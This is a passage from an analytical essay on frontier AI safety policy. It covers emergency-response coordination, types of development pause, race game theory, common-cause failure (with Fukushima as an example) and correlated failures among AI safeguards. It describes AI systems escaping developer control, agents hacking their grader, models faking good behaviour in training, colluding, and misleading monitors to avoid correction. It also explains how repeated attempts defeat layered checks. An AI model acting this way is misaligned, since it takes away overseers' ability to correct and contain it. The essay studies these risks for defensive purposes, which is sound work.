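*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for response capacity in frontier AI. Large developers' policies name dangerous capabilities and commit the company to strengthening safeguards or withholding a model if its tests find them. These measures are nearly all preventive, and each company decides when to apply its own. The policies include little about how developers, cloud providers, operators of power and water systems, and governments would work together if the safeguards failed. Mengesha gives the example of a cyberattack that spreads and disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. The people who had to respond might never have spoken to one another before.

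Mengesha thinks the gap has an economic cause. The benefits of preparation are spread across society, but the costs fall on a few companies that have to slow down, restrict a product or keep staff on standby. Suppose a company could spend £10 million on emergency drills that would avert £100 million of expected harm, including £5 million to the company itself. Society would gain £90 million, but the company would lose £5 million, so it would not run the drills. Companies also have a reason to keep their intentions vague, since a published plan weakens their position with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. In experiments Mengesha cites, players could avert a climate disaster if together they contributed enough money, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much was enough.

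The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which would work as follows:

1. An independent panel writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
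4. Drills and real incidents lead to better scenarios and plans.

To enforce the plans, the authority could require companies to put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. Companies with good plans could also earn access to public computing power or government contracts. Mengesha considers a worldwide registry unrealistic for now and would start within one country or between two. The minimum is a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises.

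Systems in other fields do parts of this job. The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the IAEA's scale for nuclear incidents lets people in different countries know at once how serious an event is. These systems developed over decades of real emergencies, which AI governance should try to avoid needing. Mengesha has not tested the registry and lists several ways it could go wrong. Companies might file plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, or press the panel to keep awkward scenarios off the list. Officials might mistake a full set of plans for proof that they were ready.

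Wildavsky would probably also have objected that a registry is itself a form of anticipation, because a central panel has to imagine the emergencies in advance. It therefore has the same weakness as a risk analysis that did not include an exploding petrol cloud. The registry would be most useful for unforeseen emergencies if the exercises taught people how the other organisations work and whom to call, since that knowledge carries over to events not on the list.

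Mengesha asks where additional effort would now do the most good, without claiming that response matters more than prevention, and accepts that prevention still dominates when the danger is existential. Because so much work already goes into prevention and so little into coordinated response, the first improvements in response may take little effort. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used the same reasoning about diminishing returns to divide the budget.

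### If nobody is left to respond

The reasoning fails if there is no second step at which people could intervene. Some researchers fear that an AI system could become powerful very suddenly and kill people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this as one of their examples, and both of the later layers would work poorly against it. The damage could grow in a single leap, leaving few opportunities to respond. The system would also be trying to reach everyone and could anticipate survival plans and act against them, for example by searching for shelters that would have protected people from a virus.

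How much this objection matters depends on the share of extinction risk that comes from failures people could still do something about. Call that share s. If better response halves the risk in those cases and does nothing in the others, total risk falls by s/2, which is 30 per cent if s is 0.6 and 5 per cent if s is 0.1. At 0.1, a preventive measure that halved the risk in every case would reduce total risk by ten times as much, so response would be a good use of money only if it were very cheap.

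Nobody has measured s, but there are reasons to doubt that it is close to zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that anyone who predicts extinction, rather than a severe disaster, has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail when people live in so many different places and circumstances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also allow that an AI catastrophe might grow through many rapid steps instead of one leap, which would give responders more chances, though each would be brief. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable. People could still act, and what they did next could determine whether it became a catastrophe. Developers already have some means of halting a model, although these may not work on a copy running on someone else's computers.

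A slower kind of failure is harder to plan for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes how people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take back control. Humanity could survive and even prosper, but it would permanently lose its influence. People might never declare an emergency, so a plan triggered by a sudden event would not take effect.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to weaken prevention to improve response when a failure could be irreversible. It is a much weaker reason to neglect response, because many AI failures would leave people able to act, and some of those could become irreversible if nobody did. It also gives planners a reason to buy response tools that work without the AI system that might fail. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Similarly, emergency teams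 that depend on the failing AI system to detect the problem, communicate or decide what to do may be unable to contain a failure they could otherwise have contained.

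## The case for holding back until the safeguards are understood

If an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to respond, and nobody yet knows how to prevent one reliably, a developer can still wait. The nuclear industry already accepts a version of this idea. INSAG-10, a report by an IAEA advisory group, opposes running a plant with one level of defence missing. It calls for all the elements of defence to be available, as a rule, while the reactor is producing power, and "an appropriate number" at other times. A plant that loses its emergency cooling therefore has to shut down, but it still needs some protection afterwards.

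The argument applies fairly directly to AI. Suppose a company has excellent filters against misuse but cannot tell whether its new model would deceive the staff who supervise it. Those filters don't prevent deception, so the company should hold the model back until it can check.

The parallel between reactors and AI is weaker than it looks. Reactor designers have to demonstrate that their safety systems can cope with the accidents in the design basis. AI has no settled design basis and no agreed list of required safeguards, so a developer and a critic can disagree about whether a model is missing any. The operator of a closed plant also usually knows what the plant needs to reopen, such as a new pump. An AI developer may have to wait for a scientific discovery that nobody can schedule.

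A safety case could partly make up for the missing list. Joe Carlsmith works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) argues that a company whose work could kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The company could not legally proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. Somebody would still have to write those standards, but could start with what the developer must demonstrate and add specific safeguards as people learnt which ones worked.

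### Four things a company could stop

People use the word "pause" for at least four different measures.

| What stops | What can continue | Main danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Release to users | Internal use and training | Misuse by outsiders |
| Internal use | Training and closely controlled tests | Harm through the company's own systems |
| Using a model to build its successor | Release, other work and safety research | AI research moving too fast for people to supervise |
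| Training | Use of existing models | New and unexpected abilities |

A company can adopt any of these without the others. A release pause does not stop a model that is misbehaving inside the company, and a training pause leaves every existing model in use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had adopted some form of all four by the end of November 2026.

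### From conditional pauses to a full halt

The mildest proposal is a conditional pause. Development continues until tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, such as copying itself onto other computers, and then stops until the developer can show that the risk is under control. Companies do not have to give up anything they already do, and safety researchers get more capable models to study. The pause works only if the tests find the ability in time.

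Carlsmith favours roughly this kind of system. He calls its purpose capability restraint, the ability to steer or slow AI development when safety requires it. The restraints would apply again at each new level of capability, and developers would have a realistic way to earn permission for the next stage. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves the problem, after which the race resumes as before.

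In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something more modest. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. People who disagree about when to slow down could all sign it, because it asks only for the means to do so. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

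Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and went further in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers could therefore have learnt little about those dangers by studying them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind about slowing down because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

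Amodei still opposed a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI is possible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

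The essay proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it would have five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside testers examine the models and can block both release and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
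4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Above certain levels of capability, companies may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The capability thresholds come closest to the nuclear rule because they make permission to continue depend on the safeguards, while the waiting period depends on how much time has passed. Amodei suggested an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. Anthropic adopted only 14 days, as an experiment, and its staff may use the new model for safety and security work during that time.

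Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if there are six more generations of models before people lose the ability to stop them, Anthropic's own wait of 14 days per generation would add 84 days in total. The proposed legal minimum would add between 360 and 540 days. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. The legal minimum would provide roughly the lower end of that, but Anthropic's version would provide less than a quarter of a year. Even these figures are generous, because they assume that capabilities do not advance during the wait, although researchers could carry on working with the previous model. Häggström also thinks six generations may be far too many.

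Others think a year or two would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the work to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown would probably have to be international. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

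Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a full halt. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with methods like today's would kill everyone. On this view, a waiting period would only postpone the disaster, and it would not matter which country built superintelligence first. Carlsmith describes how someone this pessimistic might use the time a halt provided. They might worry that ordinary alignment research would fail or lead to breakthroughs that made AI more capable, and conclude that people should either give up advanced AI or first find ways to enhance human researchers.

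Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War as evidence that humanity can make an effort on the necessary scale. As Carlsmith relates, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The example shows how much governments can do when they are frightened enough, but the Allies were fighting enemies who had already attacked them, while a halt would require rivals to agree to hold back before the harm had happened. Carlsmith doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, because many groups could build dangerous AI, governments change, and inspectors would struggle to verify that nobody was improving the algorithms. He would use whatever time there was for alignment research on real AI systems.

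### If rivals carry on

A company that pauses AI development alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic itself gave this warning in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Against SURA* (2026), supports a global pause but opposes the demand that safety-minded companies "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" whatever their rivals do. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants those companies to be ahead. They could then pause together for as long as their lead lasted and spend the time on alignment research, studying AI close to superintelligence.

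That lead might be short. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. The plan also encourages the race it is supposed to make safer. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that each side can regard itself as the good one. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that building dangerous AI quickly to make it safe is, in practice, much the same as building it quickly to win. Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that someone helping to make a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

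Carlsmith replies that rivals might also have good reason to hold back. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if Country A builds it first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose A values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at zero. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

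| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| A rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 16) = 33 |

Country A does better by rushing if its rival rushes, and by holding back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

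The result depends on what A thinks of its rival. If A thinks a world led by the rival is worth nothing, and so values the shared world at only 50, holding back together scores 0.9 × 50 = 45. Rushing alone still scores 50, so A rushes whatever the rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Carlsmith also accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway. His argument shows that cooperation could be stable, but it cannot show that today's governments see the risks as it requires.

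In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a way for one company to test its rivals' intentions. The company would stop research on making models more capable, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This limits what the company loses if it misjudges its rivals, and it can define the pause to suit its own teams without first negotiating every detail. Deciding whether others have followed is the hard part, since a rival could announce a pause and carry on in secret. Embedded evaluators would help detect this, but only in the companies and countries that admitted them.

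### Stored-up progress and lost momentum

A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in progress when it ends. Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every year. After a three-year training pause, its next model could use eight times as much as its last one, and abilities that would have appeared one at a time might arrive together. Carlsmith lists this "overhang" among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would not have had time to adapt.

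An authority strong enough to enforce a pause could prevent a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards by making companies resume in small steps, but only if the authority lasted until the pause ended. If an international agreement collapsed because one government withdrew, everyone might jump ahead at once. A release pause can create a smaller version of the same problem, since companies go on improving their models in private while the public gets no experience of them.

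Some people fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on a rush of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. This partly conflicts with the fear of a rebound, because stored-up progress is dangerous only if someone still has the money to use it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely because people would not forget something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace is probably right that AI would not be lost permanently, but people who died during a 20-year delay would still miss its benefits.

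### Flaws that appear only in use

Wildavsky's case for trial and error applies to releasing AI models. Developers cannot foresee everything that millions of people will do with a model, so withholding it leaves some of its faults undiscovered. Testing it with a small group first helps, but may miss rare faults. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, the chance of seeing it in the first 10,000 is only about 1 per cent.

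This objection is stronger against some pauses than others. If a company delays a model's release, its staff can still study the model, and delaying only the model's use in building its successor does not keep it from users at all. A conditional pause begins only when there is something dangerous to study. Pausing training early prevents the most learning, which was Amodei's complaint about the 2023 proposals.

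Developers can also find serious faults without a public release. The behaviour of OpenAI's swarm came to light while a grader was evaluating its performance, but the agents attacked unrelated targets, so even testing can harm outsiders. Where one mistake could be irreversible, developers cannot safely learn from public use. They would have to rely on isolated tests and weaker models, and accept that these may not show how the most capable models will behave.

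### Rules that protect the leaders

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses the leading companies of wanting rules that would entrench them. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why they need the government's permission to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, instead of a system of official approval. Some critics also object to relaxing antitrust law so that companies can agree on a pace. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) includes the accusation that this would let them form a cartel.

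The economic worry is reasonable. If testing and audits cost £50 million a year, they take 0.5 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of £10 billion and 50 per cent at one with revenue of £100 million. Amodei's proposal would exempt small companies that are well behind the frontier, but one that caught up would face the costs just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period might have the opposite effect, because it falls first on whoever has the most capable model and so gives the others time to catch up.

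Sacks is right that a company can slow down on its own. But Anthropic adopted 14 days when its chief executive thought the law should require at least 60, which suggests that a company will do much less while its competitors are free to continue. Liability has a more basic limit. It encourages care as long as a company can pay for the damage, but a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth, or leave nobody to sue.

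Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of the leading companies but draws a different conclusion. Because Anthropic is winning the race, Karpf does not want its chief executive to set the pace for everyone. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone outside the industry to write and enforce the rules. It does not support leaving the pace to competition, which the leading companies also control.

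### The price of waiting

Even a perfectly managed pause would delay the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might cure diseases or protect humanity from other dangers. Carlsmith uses a yearly death rate of 0.75 per cent (roughly 60 million of 8 billion people) and assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, another year's delay is worth it for people alive today if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For humanity's survival, the threshold is about 0.1 points.

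If the first year of a pause cut the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, the wait would easily be justified, both for people now alive and for the sake of future generations. If the second year cut it only to 7.5 per cent, the wait would still be justified for the sake of future generations, but not for people now alive. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only people now alive, found that a slowdown of more than a few years would generally not be worth it. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and thinks at least a few years would be justified, and possibly many more.

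This way of deciding when to resume differs from the nuclear rule. A reactor's owner has to restore the missing safeguard no matter how much electricity production is lost. Carlsmith warns that an equally fixed standard for AI, such as a formal proof of safety, could prolong a pause past the point where it does more good than harm. His alternative requires someone to estimate how much safer another year of pausing would make AI. Nobody has a reliable way to do that, and the companies with the best access to the evidence would also profit from an early restart.

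## Whether safeguards fail together

A developer cannot work out how safe a model is from each safeguard's exact failure rate alone, because safety also depends on how often the safeguards fail together. If they often fail together, spending on emergency response may do more good than spending on another preventive layer. If the same causes would also make emergency response fail, the case for waiting is stronger.

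### The beta-factor model

Multiplying the layers' chances of failure works only if they are independent. The beta-factor model corrects for shared causes. It assumes that a fraction of each layer's failures, called beta (β), comes from a cause that disables every layer at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of n layers fails with probability q, then

P(all fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β) × q]ⁿ

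If four layers each fail one time in ten and β is zero, all four fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of the time, or once in 10,000. If β is 10 per cent, the shared cause alone makes all four fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. Independent failures add less than 0.0001, so all four fail together about once in 100. That is about a hundred times as often as when β is zero, even though each layer is just as reliable.

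Suppose the owner can add only one more safeguard, either a fifth layer like the others or an emergency response that has nothing in common with them and prevents the harm half the time. The table shows the chance of harm each time an accident tests the system.

| Beta | Four layers | With a fifth layer | With a response instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.08% | 0.00018 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
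| 10% | 0.01007 | 0.01001 | 0.00503 |

With β at zero, the fifth layer is the better purchase, because it divides the risk by ten while the response only halves it. With β at 10 per cent, the fifth layer barely helps, since whatever disables the first four disables it as well. The response still halves the risk. To find where the two break even, set the results equal. For very small β this gives roughly

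0.1β + 0.00001 = ½ × (0.1β + 0.0001),

so β is about 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent. The response is the better choice as soon as more than about one failure in 1,250 has a shared cause.

Engineers use values as high as 10 per cent. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) suggests 10 per cent as a "presumably conservative" figure for a first screening to identify equipment that needs closer study. The true figure for a given set of pumps may be much lower, but it would have to be 125 times lower to reach the break-even point. The true figure is also hard to measure, because nuclear equipment rarely fails and several pieces rarely fail together, so a single plant almost never has enough data. Analysts therefore pool records from many plants and judge whether each event could have happened at the plant they are studying.

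The example assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer, when a real one might disable two out of four. The IAEA guide favours the more detailed alpha-factor model, which records how many components failed in each event. If 100 failure events in a group of four pumps included 95 with one failed pump, three with two, one with three and one with all four, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The example also assumes that the fifth layer and the response cost the same, and that a successful response prevents all the harm, which an evacuation seldom does.

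The weakness that the fifth layer shares with the others matters more. A fifth layer that the shared cause could not affect would cut the risk from about one in 100 to one in 1,000. That is a much better result than the response achieves, so the example supports buying independent safeguards, whether they prevent accidents or respond to them.

Above all, the response must not fail from the same cause as the layers. If the shared cause always disables the response, the risk falls only from 0.01007 to 0.01003, and the fifth layer is slightly better. But a partly independent response is still worth having. If it works just one time in ten when the shared cause occurs, it cuts the risk by about 10 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the fifth layer.

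### How one tsunami disabled Fukushima's safeguards

Three of the Fukushima Daiichi plant's six reactors were running when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The timings come from the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011), which the US industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) compiled with the plant's owner, TEPCO. The shaking was stronger than the design allowed for at three of the six reactors, but the running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off all power from the grid, and every emergency diesel generator started except one that was out of service for maintenance. An earthquake is also a shared cause of failure, but engineers had built the plant with enough margin to survive a stronger one than they expected.

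The sea defences at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were not built for a tsunami as large as the one that struck on 11 March 2011. The first wave arrived at 15:27 and was about four metres high, which the defences could hold back. The largest came about ten minutes later and reached 14 to 15 metres, while Units 1 to 4 stood only ten metres above sea level.

The water wrecked the shoreline pumps that drew in seawater to carry away the reactors' heat. Most of the diesel generators also needed that seawater for cooling. The flood reached generators and electrical switchgear in the basements too, and by 15:41 Units 1 to 5 had lost all alternating current. The plant's design allowed for a blackout of up to eight hours, during which batteries would run the instruments and controls. But at Units 1, 2 and 4, the water had also reached the batteries or their connections. In the control room shared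 by Units 1 and 2, the instruments failed and the lights gradually went out.

Of the 12 generators in service, 11 could no longer supply power. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, at least 11 would fail together about once in nine billion times.

A different cooling method kept a generator working through the flood only where the rest of its equipment was also out of the water's reach. Three of the plant's generators, at Units 2, 4 and 6, were cooled by air and so did not depend on the seawater pumps. The IAEA Director General's 2015 report on the accident found that the flood apparently left all three undamaged, but the switchgear for two of them was in a basement that flooded. Only the generator at Unit 6, in a separate building on higher ground, went on supplying power, which kept Unit 6 cool and later Unit 5 too.

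Different equipment also delayed the loss of cooling at Units 2 and 3, where pumps driven by the reactors' own steam kept working without alternating current. Unit 3 had cooling for about 36 hours after shutdown and Unit 2 for about 70. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once, and the IAEA estimates that damage to its core had begun within four to five hours of the tsunami.

The tsunami and earthquake disabled much of the emergency response as well. The plant had three fire engines that could have pumped water into the reactors. The tsunami damaged one, and a broken road kept another away from Units 1 to 4. A displaced fuel tank and a security gate without power delayed the third until workers broke through a different gate. Its pump was too weak to push water into Unit 1 while the pressure inside was high. The valves that should have lowered the pressure needed electricity and compressed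 air, which the plant no longer had.

Damaged roads and heavy traffic delayed the portable generators that TEPCO sent for. When they arrived, workers could not plug them directly into the flooded electrical system. Forty people dragged a 200-metre cable weighing more than a tonne through the debris to equipment at Unit 2 that still worked. According to INPO, they connected it at 15:30 on 12 March. Six minutes later, hydrogen from the damaged core of Unit 1 exploded, and debris from the blast wrecked the cable and the generator.

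The IAEA report concludes that the flood caused common-cause failures at the first three levels of defence in depth and left the operators without the means to carry out the fourth. Few had prepared for this, partly because of a belief that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable" (Dalton, 2015, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*). The response clearly lacked the independence it has in the worked example. It still had some value, because fire engines eventually restored cooling to all three damaged reactors, but by then the fuel in each had overheated.

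### Comparing the weaknesses of AI safeguards

AI safeguards do not share a basement, but they may share assumptions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined seven techniques for making AI behave as people intend:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
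- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
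- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
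| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
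| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions. They are also easy to adopt, because they fit the way companies already train models. A company could therefore apply all three, count them as three layers of defence, and lose them all if its model had learnt to fake good behaviour. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the ten are no better than one, and worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred.

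Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer of these weaknesses, but would probably cost a lot or perform worse than ordinary models. Only the last condition in the table threatens both debate and representation engineering, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. However, they knew of no highly capable general-purpose system that used debate, and nobody has shown that it would work in practice.

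The analysis is conceptual and contains no measured failure rates. The table shows the conditions under which each technique could fail, but not how likely those conditions are or how often the technique would then fail. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also chose conditions general enough to affect many techniques, which made overlaps more likely to appear. Some of their judgements are uncertain by their own account. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they accept in their discussion that both could occur.

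They also left out monitoring, safety testing and restrictions on what a model may do. These safeguards are the most likely to fail for different reasons than training does, so the overlaps among the seven techniques cannot show how well a company's whole set of safeguards would perform. The analysis is most useful for identifying which safeguards to test together.

### Measured failures

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the proposed action. The other four were language models acting as judges. The safeguards should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 actions in the test.

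The rules missed 13.4 per cent of these and one of the judges missed 10.5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.3 per cent that both missed. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would both have missed 1.1 per cent if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2 per cent. In the beta-factor model, the two judges' result corresponds to a β of about 46 per cent, more than four times the value the IAEA guide suggests for screening.

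Yang expresses the result as the number of independent layers that would do equally well. Any two judges together were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, while the rules and one judge together were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Using a judge from another company made little difference to this pattern. Part of the overlap may come from cases that are hard for any judge, but Yang could not establish how much.

Programmers have known about hard cases for decades. Knight and Leveson had people write separate programs to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI as the programmer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 48 programs that still shared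 many failures. On average, several versions together were more reliable than one, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that safeguards can fail together because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. AI models may resemble one another even more closely, so if one model writes a program, a similar model defends it and a third tests it, all three may overlook the same flaw.

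### When the threat is intelligent

The beta-factor model treats accidents as matters of chance. A tsunami might flood a basement containing switchgear by chance, but an intelligent adversary can search for that basement, or for any other rare case that every layer misses.

Even independent safeguards offer much less protection against an adversary who can keep trying. Suppose four independent layers each miss one attempt in ten. A single random attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past all four. An adversary who makes 10,000 separate attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 50,000 has a chance of over 99 per cent.

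Layers protect less well against an adversary who can defeat them one at a time. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief can open the lock in at most 40 tries. A fifth wheel would multiply the number of combinations by ten but add at most ten tries. Many weak layers are like the wheels of this lock. A single strong layer that failed once in 10,000 times and revealed nothing about an attacker's progress would protect equally well against accidents and far better against the thief.

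Yang's experiment had no adversary, and Yang warns against relying on its results where one exists, because someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Adversaries are a practical concern, since researchers have published attacks that defeat safeguards on language models.

The adversary could also be the AI model itself. A model that wanted to avoid correction might behave well in training, pass its safety tests and mislead the system monitoring it. Its aim would then be a shared cause of failure in all three layers, even if engineers had built them on quite different principles. How far it could succeed depends on what it knows and can do. It might persuade a human reviewer to approve an action, for example, but it cannot send data over a network connection that does not exist.

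Even weak layers can help stop an adversary, because failed attempts may be noticed. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1 per cent chance that someone notices and stops the attack for good. An adversary who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each try then has about a 1 per cent chance of getting through before being caught. The thief with the clicking lock still has at least a 67 per cent chance, because 40 tries give others few chances to notice. Layers therefore work much better against an adversary if failed attempts reveal little about them and someone is ready to act on an alarm.

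The argument against many weak layers is strongest when the adversary is patient, well informed and hard to detect. It is less useful to AI developers because they have no strong layer to use instead. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out that nobody understands machine learning well enough to rely on one nearly perfect safeguard. Until someone does, the practical choice for developers is mostly whether their weak layers share the same weaknesses.

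### Diversity, separation and testing

In a list of lessons from the Fukushima accident, the IAEA affirmed that defence in depth was still valid, but called for more independence and diversity at every level, and for better ways to limit an accident as well as prevent it.

The 1992 IAEA guide shows how engineers analyse shared failures, using the example of a pump that fails because moisture has got into its control cabinet. A steam leak had made the room humid, and a maintenance crew had not sealed the cabinet properly. If the crew made the same mistake on every cabinet in the room, all the pumps could fail at once. Inspecting the seals would prevent some of these failures. Assigning the pumps to different crews would not reduce the number of mistakes, but it would make it less likely that one crew's habit disabled every pump.

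*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends diversifying safety systems by having them measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. Engineers also have to check the components inside the equipment, because two different machines may contain the same part.

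AI developers can get some diversity, though buying models from several companies may not provide much. Yang's fixed rules improved panels of judges more than an extra judge did. Across the four possible panels of three judges, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that the panels had missed, while a fourth judge caught 22. The gap narrows to 31 against 21 if sending a case to a human reviewer counts as catching it. But fixed rules work only where somebody has foreseen the danger. They missed 52.9 per cent of a set of cases from areas they did not target.

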